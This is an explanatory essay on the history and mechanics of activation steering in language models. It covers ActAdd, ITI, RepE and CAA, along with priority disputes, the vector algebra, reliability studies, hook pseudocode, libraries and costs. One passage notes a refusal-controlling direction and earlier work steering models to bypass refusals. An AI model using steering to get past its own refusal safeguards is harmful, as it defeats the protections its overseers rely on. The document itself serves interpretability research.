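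Most of this criticism is fair. The group cited most of the branches he listed, including the smile vector, and the steps of the recipe were familiar in other settings. But the criticism does not refute the narrower claim that nobody had steered a language model by adding vectors that had not been optimised. Steinhardt wrote that he would be surprised if nobody had tried modifying activations to control text, but he wasn't sure. One reader offered a possible precedent, a 2022 conference paper that built a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary to indicate the expected kind of answer, but nobody in the discussion examined how similar its method was.

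The commenters did not discuss what his view implies about independence. If the idea was already well explored in vision models and word vectors, two groups could easily have carried it over to language models within weeks of each other without any contact. The more obvious that step was, the less suspicious the timing looks. The same reasoning makes the discovery less significant, and it fits Ogburn and Thomas's account of invention.

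The argument seems to have affected how Turner and colleagues presented their work. Their August preprint includes a table that sorts earlier methods by how they obtain their vectors and by whether they change weights or activations. Task arithmetic is in the row for differences after fine-tuning, and ActAdd is in the row for differences between pairs of prompts. Dan H had asked for this kind of comparison, although the table only classifies the methods and doesn't test them against each other.

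### What RepE's senior author had read

Dan H is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety and last author of the RepE paper. Dan H's profile on a related forum links to danhendrycks.com and lists the center's newsletters. In comments from 2024, Dan H calls the RepE paper "our paper" and passes on messages from Andy Zou, its first author.

RepE's independence is easier to judge than ITI's. Hendrycks had read the GPT-2-XL post and argued about it in public more than four months before the RepE preprint came out on 2 October 2023. His co-authors may have started some of their experiments before May, but RepE does not claim to be independent. Zou and colleagues cite ITI, the Othello paper and ActAdd, which they describe as the culmination of a series of blog posts, and say they are "building on this line of work". They also used a variant of ActAdd as a baseline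 and repeated the Eiffel Tower experiment.

On steering, RepE is therefore follow-up work. Its methods for reading concepts draw on more varied sources, including CCS and a long series of studies that located concepts in vision models. The use of PCA in RepE's main method is only weak evidence of a link to Turner's group. In *Open problems in activation engineering*, the group suggested applying PCA to a batch of activations and steering along the directions it found. Zou and colleagues instead apply PCA to differences between paired activations, and it is such a standard tool that they hardly needed the suggestion.

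Hendrycks and Zou were later on the other side of a priority dispute. In April 2024, a group including Andy Arditi posted evidence that a single direction controls whether chat models refuse requests. Dan H relayed a complaint from Zou that the RepE paper had already shown this and deserved a citation. Arditi's group disputed that their work duplicated RepE but agreed that they should have cited it, and they added a section on related work. Another commenter pointed to an even earlier forum post on steering models to bypass refusals. As in 2023, the two sides disagreed about how similar an earlier experiment must be to count as a precedent.

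### CAA and the grades for each pair

CAA's link to ActAdd is easier to establish, since Turner co-wrote CAA and it openly builds on ActAdd. Its use of averaging was not new either. Turner's group had noted in the GPT-2-XL post that the smile vector was averaged over many images, while each of the group's own vectors came from a single pair of prompts. ITI had also used averages, and the group was discussing ITI in public by the summer of 2023.

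The relation between CAA and RepE is less clear. Their preprints appeared about two months apart, but Panickssery was already working on CAA before Zou and colleagues published RepE, and had posted early experiments on steering sycophancy in July 2023.

The gap in the table is the time between the first public versions of the two works, including forum posts. "Parallel" means that both groups had started before they learned of each other's work.

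| Pair | Gap | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent steering vectors and ActAdd | 12 months | Turner's group credits the 2022 paper, but its method grew out of the maze experiments | Parallel at best |
| Latent steering vectors and ITI | 13 months | Li's group cites the 2022 paper, but its method grew out of the Othello work and CCS | Parallel at best |
| REMEDI and ActAdd | 40 days | The maze vectors were public before REMEDI | Probably parallel |
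| ActAdd and ITI | 24 days | Li's group cites the post, but submitted its paper within four days of it | Parallel, and possibly strictly independent |
| ActAdd and RepE | 142 days | Hendrycks had read the post, and the RepE authors say they build on this work | Follow-up for steering |
| ITI and RepE | 118 days | The RepE authors cite ITI and say they build on this work | Follow-up for steering |
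| ActAdd and CAA | 7 months | Turner worked on both, and CAA keeps the subtraction | Follow-up |
| ITI and CAA | 6 months | Turner's group knew of ITI, but CAA starts from ActAdd | Follow-up in part |
| RepE and CAA | 2 months | Panickssery's early experiments were public before RepE | Probably parallel |
| Function vectors and task vectors | About a day | Neither group had time to use the other's preprint | Probably strictly independent |

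## Whether the groups found the same thing

At least two groups probably discovered activation steering independently, but it counts as a multiple discovery only if they found the same thing. Most of the methods start with a model's activations on texts that have some property and on texts that don't, but they compute a vector from these activations in different ways. ActAdd subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on another, CAA and the standard version of ITI subtract averages, a linear probe learns weights, and RepE uses PCA. Algebra shows how much these vectors can differ on the same data, and experiments since 2023 show how much the choice of method affects a model's output.

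### The assumption behind a fixed vector

Adding the same vector to every input makes sense if the linear representation hypothesis holds. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* describes this as the claim that concepts people can interpret lie along linear subspaces of a model's activation space. In the simplest case, each concept has a single direction, and an activation is a sum of two parts:

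h = r + c u

Here u is the direction for the concept, c measures how strongly the concept is present, and r is everything else in the activation. If u is the same in every context, and r is the same on average with and without the concept, then the difference in means is a multiple of u, and adding it changes only c.

Real activations only partly fit this picture. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for statements about cities was almost perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added. Any single truth direction would therefore be a compromise between the two, and different methods can arrive at different compromises.

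Some of the work from 2022 and 2023 relies on less than the full hypothesis. Hendel and colleagues replaced an activation outright, which works if the activation contains the rule in any form. The 2022 search for a vector that produces one sentence relies on even less, because gradient descent can find any vector that produces the sentence, however it does so. Subramani and colleagues did rely on the hypothesis when they added and subtracted averages to change the sentiment of reviews.

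### How a probe moves away from the difference in means

Training a logistic probe, p = sigmoid(w · h), changes its weights w to raise the average log probability of the correct labels. The gradient of that average is the mean of (y − p)h over the examples, where y is 1 for an example with the property and 0 for one without it.

If w starts at zero, p is ½ for every example, so y − p is either +½ or −½. Write μ₊ for the average activation with the property and μ₋ for the average without it. When the two classes are the same size, the gradient is

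½(½μ₊) − ½(½μ₋) = ¼(μ₊ − μ₋)

The first step of training therefore points exactly along the difference in means. Im and Li (2025) give this derivation in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* and warn that later steps can move far from that direction.

Where the later steps lead depends on how the activations vary within each class. Suppose that both classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance C, a matrix that records how much the activations vary in each direction. Write m for the difference in means. The weights that classify best are then

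w = C⁻¹m

The inverse of C reduces the weight on directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a difference between two averages is less informative when individual examples are widely scattered.

Take an invented case in which each activation has only two numbers. The difference in means is (2, 1), the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. Dividing each part of m by its variance gives a probe direction of (0.5, 1). The cosine similarity between the two directions is

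(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √1.25) = 0.8

which is an angle of about 37 degrees. The probe direction classifies 76% of examples correctly, compared with 73% for the difference in means. For steering, the order is reversed if the aim is to make activations without the property resemble those with it. Adding m moves one average exactly onto the other. No multiple of the probe direction can do this, and even the best one leaves 60% of the distance.

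An appendix to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes this problem. It shows two elongated clouds of points and explains that the line that best separates them need not be perpendicular to the line between their averages. Marks and Tegmark gave much the same explanation for their own results in October 2023.

The formula C⁻¹m also assumes far more examples than dimensions. ITI roughly meets this condition, since each head's output has 128 numbers and the probes trained on more than 4,000 answers. Each CAA vector for the smaller Llama 2 has 4,096 numbers and comes from at most 1,000 pairs. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any labelling perfectly, and the direction it learns depends on when training stops and how strong the penalty on large weights is. A strong penalty keeps the probe close to the difference in means. This may partly explain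 why Tigges and colleagues found the two directions almost identical for sentiment, while Zou and colleagues found a probe direction that classified well but barely steered the model.

### When PCA finds the same direction

In matrix terms, RepE's direction is the leading eigenvector of

mmᵀ + D

where D is the covariance of the differences. PCA finds the difference in means exactly if the differences vary equally in all directions, or don't vary at all.

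In the two-number example, independent noise in the two members of each pair doubles the variances to 8 and 2. The matrix then has the rows (12, 2) and (2, 3), and its leading direction is about (1, 0.21). This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the difference in means, so PCA comes closer to that difference than the fully trained probe does.

That result depends on not centring the differences, that is, not subtracting their average first. Centring removes mmᵀ and leaves only D. In the example, PCA would then pick (1, 0), which still has a cosine of 0.89 with m, but only because the noise happens to be largest where m is largest. If the variances of the two numbers were 1 and 4 instead, the cosine would be 0.80 without centring and 0.45 with it.

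RepE's reversed signs guard against this. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference. This leaves the uncentred matrix unchanged because the signs cancel when each difference is multiplied by itself. For concepts such as truthfulness, they pair unlabelled examples at random, which mixes the signs anyway. About half of those pairs contain two examples of the same kind and add only noise. In the two-number example, this noise lowers the cosine from 0.97 to 0.94.

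The RepE appendix describes normalising the differences before PCA, but doesn't specify whether this includes subtracting their average. Because the differences have mixed signs, subtracting it should hardly affect the direction. RepE's own method therefore gives a direction close to the difference in means, as long as the concept is the main thing that varies within pairs.

Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the sampled examples shared some superficial feature, and PCA picked up that feature instead of the intended concept. When they took the direction from 50 science questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's score on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 trials.

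Later descriptions of the method differ on the signs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which has the same effect as reversing every second one. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers two versions. One subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations, which leaves half the difference and its opposite. These average to zero, so the result is the same as PCA on the differences without centring. The other version applies PCA to the raw differences. If the PCA routine subtracts their average, as standard routines do, it discards the difference in means. Two programs that both use PCA on paired differences can therefore steer in quite different directions.

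### Comparisons on the same model

*Inference-Time Intervention* contains the earliest direct comparison of directions. The comparison used LLaMA-7B and the attention heads that the probes had selected, with the strength tuned separately for each direction. The score is again the product of truth and informativeness on TruthfulQA.

| Direction | Strength, in standard deviations | True and informative |
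|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 30.5% |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% |
| Unsupervised (CCS) | 5 | 33.4% |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% |

Steering strongly in a random direction had almost no effect, so the gains depend on the direction and not just on disturbing the model. The difference in means improved the score almost three times as much as the probe weights did, as the geometry would suggest. This gap is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper's appendix lists a standard deviation of 0.0495 for the difference in means over five runs. This appears to be a fraction, which would make the standard deviation about five points, compared with a lead of 7.5 points over the probe.

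Im and Li made a broader comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They added every vector to the residual stream at layer 13 and chose the best multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on separate questions. The table shows the average probability of the target answer on multiple-choice questions. ("One-boxing" is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory.)

| Behaviour | Difference in means | Probe weights | PCA of differences |
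|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 69% | 42% | 47% |
| Corrigibility | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| One-boxing | 65% | 54% | 51% |
| Refusal | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| Self-awareness | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Survival instinct | 62% | 43% | 55% |
| Wealth seeking | 64% | 56% | 54% |

They label the columns CAA, ITI and RepE, and conclude that CAA's vector is the best. The labels are misleading, because ITI as published uses a difference in means in selected heads, while their version uses probe weights in the residual stream. Their version of RepE also seems to leave out the sign reversal. They say the first component is undefined when all the differences are identical, but this is true only if PCA subtracts the average first. The poor PCA results are what the algebra predicts for centred differences. For refusal, the target answer had a probability of 64% when they added the PCA vector and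 63% when they subtracted it, so the vector had almost no effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the method Zou and colleagues used.

The comparison with the probe is more informative, but the vectors' directions may not be the main reason for the gap. When Im and Li plotted activations for corrigibility, the probe and the difference in means gave similar directions, but the probe's vector was much shorter. A multiplier of at most 3 may not have made up for the difference in length. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the answers, the probe's vector had a larger effect than the difference in means for three of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility, ratings differed by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale between adding and subtracting the probe's vector, compared with 2.3 for the difference in means.

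Im and Li also prove that the difference in means is the best constant vector, measured by squared error, for moving activations without a behaviour onto the paired activations with it. Mazzawi and colleagues used the same fact about averages to replace instructions. The proof concerns distances between activations, which may not correspond to what the model then writes, and it doesn't cover inputs that already show the behaviour. When Im and Li tested only the questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the difference in means lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The shorter probe vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. CAA's higher overall scores came from questions on which the unsteered model didn't favour the target answer.

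AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, added prompting and fine-tuning to the comparison. They tested whether each method could get two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model to work a given concept into otherwise useful answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference in means did much worse than either, though it steered better than PCA or probe weights. In a separate test of detecting concepts in text, it was among the best methods. As with the probe in Zou and colleagues' experiment, a direction that detected a concept well could still control it only weakly.

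Nobody has settled which method is best. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) extracts vectors by difference in means, by logistic regression and by a kernel method. The kernel method can learn curved boundaries but still yields one direction. The paper scales all three vectors to length one, which avoids the problem with length in Im and Li's comparison. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (August 2026) says the best method is still unclear. It uses differences in means because they are simple and no other method was clearly better.

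*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether there is a single best direction. It compares difference-in-means vectors with the first principal component of the activations for several traits in a Llama and a Qwen model. The effects of the two vectors never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, the difference was 0.19, even though the vectors were about 123 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of −0.54).

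The paper takes this as evidence that many different vectors can produce the same behaviour. That may well be true, but two vectors with little effect would also pass a test of equivalence, so the result is strongest evidence where both vectors clearly change the output. PCA also leaves the sign of a component undetermined, so a negative cosine could partly reflect the choice of sign.

### Effects that vary from one input to the next

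Most results from 2023 are averages over many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) checked the effect of steering on individual inputs. They made CAA vectors for 40 datasets, most from the collection of evaluations Panickssery and colleagues had used, and tested the vectors on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model.

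For each question, they measured how much the model preferred the target answer at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A steep upward slope means steering works well. A downward slope means adding the vector makes the target answer less likely, and they call inputs with this slope anti-steerable. Every dataset contained some anti-steerable inputs, and in several they made up almost half of the total. The questions testing preference for immediate reward, which CAA had appeared to steer well in 2023, fell into two separate groups with different slopes.

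Some of the variation came from the form of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the target answer was A as often as B and, where relevant, "Yes" as often as "No". The models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other, and which letter was easier depended on the dataset. The vector for corrigibility worked better when the target answer was B, and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Averaging removes the difference between the letters from CAA's vector, but the model can still respond differently to the same vector depending on which letter is the target.

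The datasets that were hard to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be hard in Qwen, so the difficulty is probably not specific to one model. Tan and colleagues also made vectors with ordinary prompts and applied them when the prompt told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. The vectors mostly still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. This limits their usefulness, since people mainly want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

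Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training activations. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), reports the work at greater length. It covers 36 datasets of the same kind on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with 250 pairs for each vector and 500 test questions. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

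Two properties of the training activations predicted where steering would work. One was how closely the differences for individual pairs lined up with their average. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, most of these differences pointed in a similar direction, while in the hardest they were scattered and some were perpendicular to the average. The other was how far apart the two sets of activations were along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Where the sets overlapped heavily, the vector had weaker effects and moved more questions the wrong way.

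Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model, but it fits the linear representation hypothesis well. Under that hypothesis, a fixed vector works when h = r + cu is a good description, and otherwise no method of averaging will make it work.

The thesis also trained a logistic probe and a related classifier on 1,000 activations for each dataset and found directions with much less overlap, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence of a hidden linear representation than it looks, because with 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups it has been trained on.

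### Formula, location and data

These experiments are relevant to two claims about the 2023 work. One is that the groups made a single discovery in several forms. The other is that their methods differ in substance, because they intervene in different parts of the network and use different data.

The formulas support the first claim. ITI and CAA both use a difference in means, and ActAdd uses the same subtraction with only one pair. RepE's PCA usually gives nearly the same result. The average of activations that Todd and colleagues first tried also becomes a difference in means when Jorgensen and colleagues' mean-centring is applied, with ordinary text as the contrasting set.

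The number of pairs can still matter a lot. Braun measured how closely the differences from single pairs agree with their average, which roughly compares ActAdd with CAA, though on multiple-choice questions rather than pairs like "Love" and "Hate". One pair would give nearly the same vector as hundreds where the differences agree, but mostly noise where they are scattered. This helps explain why Panickssery and colleagues found ActAdd unreliable across behaviours even though the two methods use the same subtraction. For most of the 36 datasets, about 150 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500 pairs.

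How well a vector works depends on where it is added. In LLaMA-7B, *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a score of 42.3% when shifting only selected heads and 35.4% when shifting all of them, each at its best strength. Choosing individual numbers within the heads' outputs gave 39.2% but damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text much more. Im and Li tried four points within each layer of Llama 2 and generally got the best results from the residual stream in the middle layers. Neither experiment compares selected heads with the residual stream on the same data, so it is unclear how much ITI gained from working on heads. ITI's shifts amount to adding constant vectors to the residual stream at several layers, so the choice of heads mainly limits which vectors it can add.

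The choice of data changes the direction more than the choice of formula did in the two-number example. Braun and colleagues kept CAA's formula and varied only the training prompts, adding instructions or worked examples and sometimes leaving out the answer letter. For the same behaviour, the seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest figure is not far from that of unrelated vectors, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Part of the reason is that some activations came from just before the model chose an answer letter and others from just after it had read one, and the model computes different things at those two points.

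All seven kinds of vector nevertheless had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly better than the others. They tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Agreement was much weaker on individual questions, and vectors made with five worked examples often helped where other vectors did harm. Two vectors can therefore have the same average effect and still act differently on most inputs. The 2023 papers offer little more than comparisons of average scores, which can't show that two groups found the same direction.

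The groups all found that adding a vector made from a model's own activations can shift its output, on average, in a chosen direction while leaving the text readable. The later tests confirm this, but they don't support the stronger claim that each group had located the model's one representation of truth, honesty or sycophancy, because the vectors depend heavily on the prompts and often fail on single inputs. The timing is also less remarkable if many different vectors can shift the same behaviour, since several groups working with different data and different parts of the network could then all succeed within a few months without finding one correct formula.

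## Which models and code the studies used

If many different vectors can shift the same behaviour, somebody could have found one before 2023. Two possible reasons the discoveries came in 2023 are that researchers had models whose weights anyone could download and code that made activations easy to read and change. The table lists what each group used.

| Work | Main models | Release of the models | Code for reading and changing activations |
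|---|---|---|---|
| Latent steering vectors, May 2022 | GPT-2, 117M | February 2019 | Own code |
| ActAdd, May 2023 | GPT-2-XL; later trials on GPT-J, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA | November 2019 for GPT-2-XL | TransformerLens |
| ITI, June 2023 | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna | February and March 2023 | baukit |
| RepE, October 2023 | Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna | July 2023; March to June 2023 | Own wrappers around layers |
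| Function vectors, October 2023 | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 | June 2021; February 2022; July 2023 | baukit |
| Task vectors, October 2023 | GPT-J, Pythia, LLaMA | June 2021; early 2023; February 2023 | Own PyTorch hooks |
| CAA, December 2023 | Llama 2, base and chat | July 2023 | Own wrappers around layers |

Every model in the table has open weights. Only the companies that owned the large closed models could do this work without them. Turner and colleagues point out that users can't apply ActAdd to a commercial model, because the software running the model has to store and expose its activations. OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3 returned only text and the probabilities of a few likely tokens, which isn't enough for any of these methods. However, some of the open weights had been available for years before anyone used them for steering.

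### LLaMA and its descendants

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, which let anybody get them.

Two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA followed. On 13 March, a Stanford group presented Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. On 30 March, a team from several universities presented Vicuna, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Both models answered questions and followed instructions much better than plain LLaMA, which only continues text.

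Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. It published both base and chat versions. Outside researchers could now study the internals of a model that a large company had trained to refuse harmful requests, and compare it with the same model before that training.

The steering groups adopted these models quickly. The ITI preprint appeared 102 days after LLaMA and 68 days after Vicuna, and RepE appeared 76 days after Llama 2. The leak probably mattered less to these groups than to hobbyists, since a university group could apply to Meta for access.

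### Which experiments needed the newer models

Open weights are most plausible as an explanation for ITI, RepE and CAA. ITI needs a model that can give a sensible answer. RepE's honesty experiment needs a model that will act honest or dishonest when told to, and Zou and colleagues studied such behaviours only in chat models because they emerge with instruction tuning. CAA's tests of refusal would make little sense on a model not trained to refuse.

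Even so, parts of this work could have come earlier. Collin Burns and colleagues had found truth directions in 2022 using GPT-J, T0 and other models that were all public by the end of 2021. T0 could already answer questions posed in plain language, so a group could have tried something like ITI on those models a year before LLaMA, though probably with weaker answers. Zou and colleagues ran their reading method on DeBERTa, a 2020 Microsoft model that classifies text rather than writing it, where it beat Burns's method by a wide margin. The reading half of RepE therefore didn't depend on Llama 2. The function-vector experiments worked on GPT-J, which had been public for more than two years.

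ActAdd is the clearest evidence that open weights alone don't explain the timing, because GPT-2-XL had been open for three and a half years when Turner's group steered it. The group first tried the small and medium versions of GPT-2, but their text was so poor that it was hard to tell whether the vector or the model was failing. It therefore needed GPT-2-XL, the largest version, although Subramani and colleagues had needed only the smallest. Several striking results came within Turner's first hour of using the technique, so if only open weights had been missing, someone could have got similar results in 2020.

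Model size limited what steering could do. Turner's group had failed to make GPT-2-XL write French. A reader of the forum post then got the smallest GPT-2 to produce French-looking text by adding 56 vectors, made from sentences that began in English and ended in French. The words were mostly nonsense, but so was the text that the unsteered model wrote after a French prompt. In further trials, GPT-2-XL couldn't write French either, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) managed a little, and GPT-J could do it. The original failure was therefore at least partly due to a limitation of GPT-2 that no vector could have fixed.

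The new models largely explain why researchers were steering honesty, refusal and sycophancy by the autumn of 2023, but not why nobody published the method of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's until May of that year.

### How a hook works

Researchers who have a model's weights still need a way to reach its internal activations, because ordinary code for running a model returns only its output. They mostly use hooks. A hook is a function attached to a layer. Whenever the layer runs, the software calls the function with the layer's input and output. The function can store the output or return a different one for the next layer to use.

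The following pseudocode steers GPT-2-XL with "Love" minus "Hate". Layer numbers start at one, so the output of layer 5 is the input of layer 6.

```
function save(layer, input, output):
    saved = copy of output            # changes nothing

function add(layer, input, output):
    output[first positions] += c * v
    return output                     # layer 6 receives this

attach save to layer 5
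run the model on " Love";   a = saved
run the model on " Hate";   b = saved
detach save

v = a - b
attach add to layer 5
generate text from "I hate you because"
```

The two functions are nearly the whole method, but the last line can add the vector in the wrong place. To save time, most text-generation software processes the full prompt once and then only the newest token on each later pass. On those passes, the newest token is in the first position, so the hook would add the vector to it. The demonstration code from Turner's group avoids this by making the hook do nothing when it receives a single token. ITI's shift, by contrast, has to apply to every new token.

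Turner and colleagues settled on adding the steering vector at the front of the prompt. They found that adding it later steered more strongly, but adding it at the last token reliably broke the syntax.

Since `save` and `add` are separate, Turner's group could attach them to different layers to find out where the steering information comes from. They took the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" before the first layer, where the model has only looked up the words, and added it before layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. The text became barely angrier, if at all. The difference taken just before layer 2 had a larger effect, though some samples were abusive and others kind. The difference taken at layer 20 itself produced the strongest anger.

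The group concluded that the layers in between do most of the processing. This is probably broadly right, but activations in the first layers have much smaller norms, so vectors from those layers had a weaker effect at the same coefficient.

### What the libraries added

Most of these groups ran their models in PyTorch. Since version 1.2, from August 2019, a PyTorch hook has been able to replace a layer's output by returning a new one. According to a PyTorch developer guide, calling a layer first runs any hooks that may change its input, then the layer's own computation, then the hooks on its output. Everything in the pseudocode was therefore possible before OpenAI released GPT-2-XL. Plain hooks are fiddly, though, because the researcher has to find out what each model's code calls its layers and what format they return their results in, and must remember to detach the hook afterwards.

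David Bau, who co-wrote the function-vector paper, packaged *baukit*, a library that simplifies access to a network's activations. He describes it as a kit of his "secret tools" for trying out research ideas. The user names a layer and runs the model inside a `Trace` block, which makes the layer's activations available as a variable. `TraceDict` does the same for several layers at once, which suits a method like ITI that changes heads in many layers. The library works on any PyTorch network, including image models.

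Ecosyste.ms dates the *baukit* repository to 15 February 2022. That date doesn't show when the code was added, but Bau had shared both functions as a single file in *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model* by 1 April 2022, more than a year before ITI.

TransformerLens is more specialised. *TransformerLens* lists Neel Nanda as its creator and Joseph Bloom as its maintainer. Nanda built it for reverse-engineering models like GPT-2 and first released it in 2022 as EasyTransformer. It loads an open model into its own version of the transformer code, with standard names for all intermediate results. One command runs a prompt and returns the output and all the activations, and the user can add functions that edit, remove or replace any activation. Code written for one supported model usually works on another after the user changes the model name.

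Turner and colleagues list TransformerLens 1.4.0 and PyTorch 1.13.1 among their software. Members of the group said they had used TransformerLens to store activations in all their experiments, but were thinking of dropping it to save memory.

One reader thought TransformerLens might have made the second prompt unnecessary, because by default the library subtracts the mean from whatever each component adds to the residual stream. In a blind comparison with a coefficient of 5, the reader judged the text from "Love" alone more loving 15 times and the text from "Love" minus "Hate" 12 times. Turner replied that pairs had worked better in early tests, but he had no experiment to cite. The library can't explain the near-tie, because GPT-2 itself subtracts the same mean before each component reads the residual stream. Apart from rounding, the results should be the same in any library.

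The other groups' public repositories use a mix of tools. The code for ITI and for function vectors imports baukit, while Hendel and colleagues wrote their own hooks. The RepE and CAA repositories replace each layer with a wrapper, an object that runs the original layer and then adds the vector to its output. A wrapper does the same job as a hook in a few dozen lines of code.

These choices follow personal connections fairly closely. Function vectors came from Bau's group, and Bau had also written the Othello paper with Kenneth Li. Tigges and colleagues, including Nanda, used TransformerLens for their work on sentiment. ActAdd and ITI used different libraries and models, so neither group can have started by adapting the other's code. One could still have borrowed an idea from the other.

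### Discovery or replication

Most of the groups could have made their discoveries without the libraries. Subramani and colleagues presented their vectors in May 2022, after months of review, so they must have done most of their experiments before baukit had a repository. RepE, CAA and the task-vector work used code that the researchers wrote themselves. Turner's group relied on TransformerLens for GPT-2-XL, but it had already run the maze experiments with circrl, a small hook library by its member Monte MacDiarmid, and could surely have written hooks for GPT-2-XL too.

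A weaker but more defensible claim is that good tools make it easy to try speculative experiments, such as adding "Love" minus "Hate" to a language model. Turner's group also needed to try many prompt pairs, layers and coefficients, which is tedious if every change means working through the model's code. TransformerLens was less than a year old when the group used it, so its release fits the timing of the discoveries much better than GPT-2-XL's does. But one case is weak evidence, particularly as baukit had been available for longer without a similar burst of steering papers.

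The tools were also far from polished. On 4 May 2023, nine days before the GPT-2-XL post, a newcomer to the field announced *nice-hooks* (2023), a library for working with PyTorch hooks. The newcomer had joined an interpretability hackathon a few weeks earlier and been struck by "how bad the tooling is in this area". An experienced group could work around problems that might have made a newcomer give up.

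The record of which models and code the studies used can rule out some explanations. Llama 2 can't have influenced work done before July 2023, and LLaMA can't explain an experiment on GPT-2. The record can also show what an experiment depended on. ITI, for example, needed a model that could answer questions. But it can't show what would have happened without TransformerLens. Turner's group might have written its own hooks in a day, or might have spent that spring on something else.

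There is much better evidence that the tools helped with replication. Turner's group published notebooks that ran in a web browser, with the small GPT-2 on a free account and GPT-2-XL on a paid one. The reader with the French vectors described the code for the first attempt as very short. GPT-J ran out of memory on the same service and took some further work to load, but it then ran with TransformerLens and the group's code. The reader had extended the method to a model four times the size of the original without help from Turner's group.

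Kenneth Li, under the username likenneth, shared *honest llama2 chat 7B*, a copy of Llama 2 with ITI built in, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It needed no hooks because a model can store ITI's constant shifts among its parameters. Users could load it with a few lines of standard code if they let it run some code that came with the model. Li didn't have a large enough GPU to do the same for the bigger versions of Llama 2, and published his code for anyone who did.

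### pyvene and nnsight

Later libraries made interventions easier to describe and share. *pyvene* (2024), from Stanford, lets a researcher specify in a short configuration which part of a PyTorch model to change and how. The change can be fixed, like a steering vector, or trainable, and others can load the altered model. A tutorial by Zhengxuan Wu shows how to do activation addition with pyvene. Li's repository for ITI, which originally used baukit, added a pyvene version in early 2024.

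A July 2024 preprint describes nnsight, software from Bau's circle that lets researchers write changes to a model as if they were editing ordinary variables. In its example, a few lines of code set three numbers inside layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, and the model then continues "The truth is the" with "lie". The software first records the changes as a graph, then carries them out during the forward pass. Because the graph is separate from the model, a researcher can send it to a shared server and experiment on an open-weight model too large for the lab's own machines.

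## What steering cost compared with fine-tuning and prompting

Once researchers had an open-weight model and a way to attach hooks, steering it took little computation, which is another possible reason for the burst of work in 2023. An ActAdd vector takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and no backward pass, so any machine that can run a model can also steer it. Turner and colleagues wrote that training a frontier model takes millions of times more computation than running one, presumably meaning training from scratch. Fine-tuning on a small dataset, the realistic alternative to steering, takes far less.

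### What the groups measured

Turner's group measured how much ActAdd slows a model down. They ran models of 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters on batches of 32 sequences of 64 random tokens, with and without a vector made from a short test sentence and an empty prompt. As size increased, the percentage slowdown stayed roughly flat in Meta's OPT models and fell in the GPT models. The timing seems to include the passes that create the vector, but a user can save the vector and skip those passes afterwards.

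ITI needs labelled data. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports using as few as 40 samples to find the heads and directions. Each sample is a question with about seven labelled answers, so 40 samples provide nearly 300 labels. The researchers used about 40 more questions to choose the number of heads and the intervention strength, for a total of 81.

Panickssery and colleagues made a CAA vector in under five minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 examples took them 10 minutes on two GPUs. Fine-tuning therefore used at least four times as much GPU time, but the difference was only about 15 GPU-minutes.

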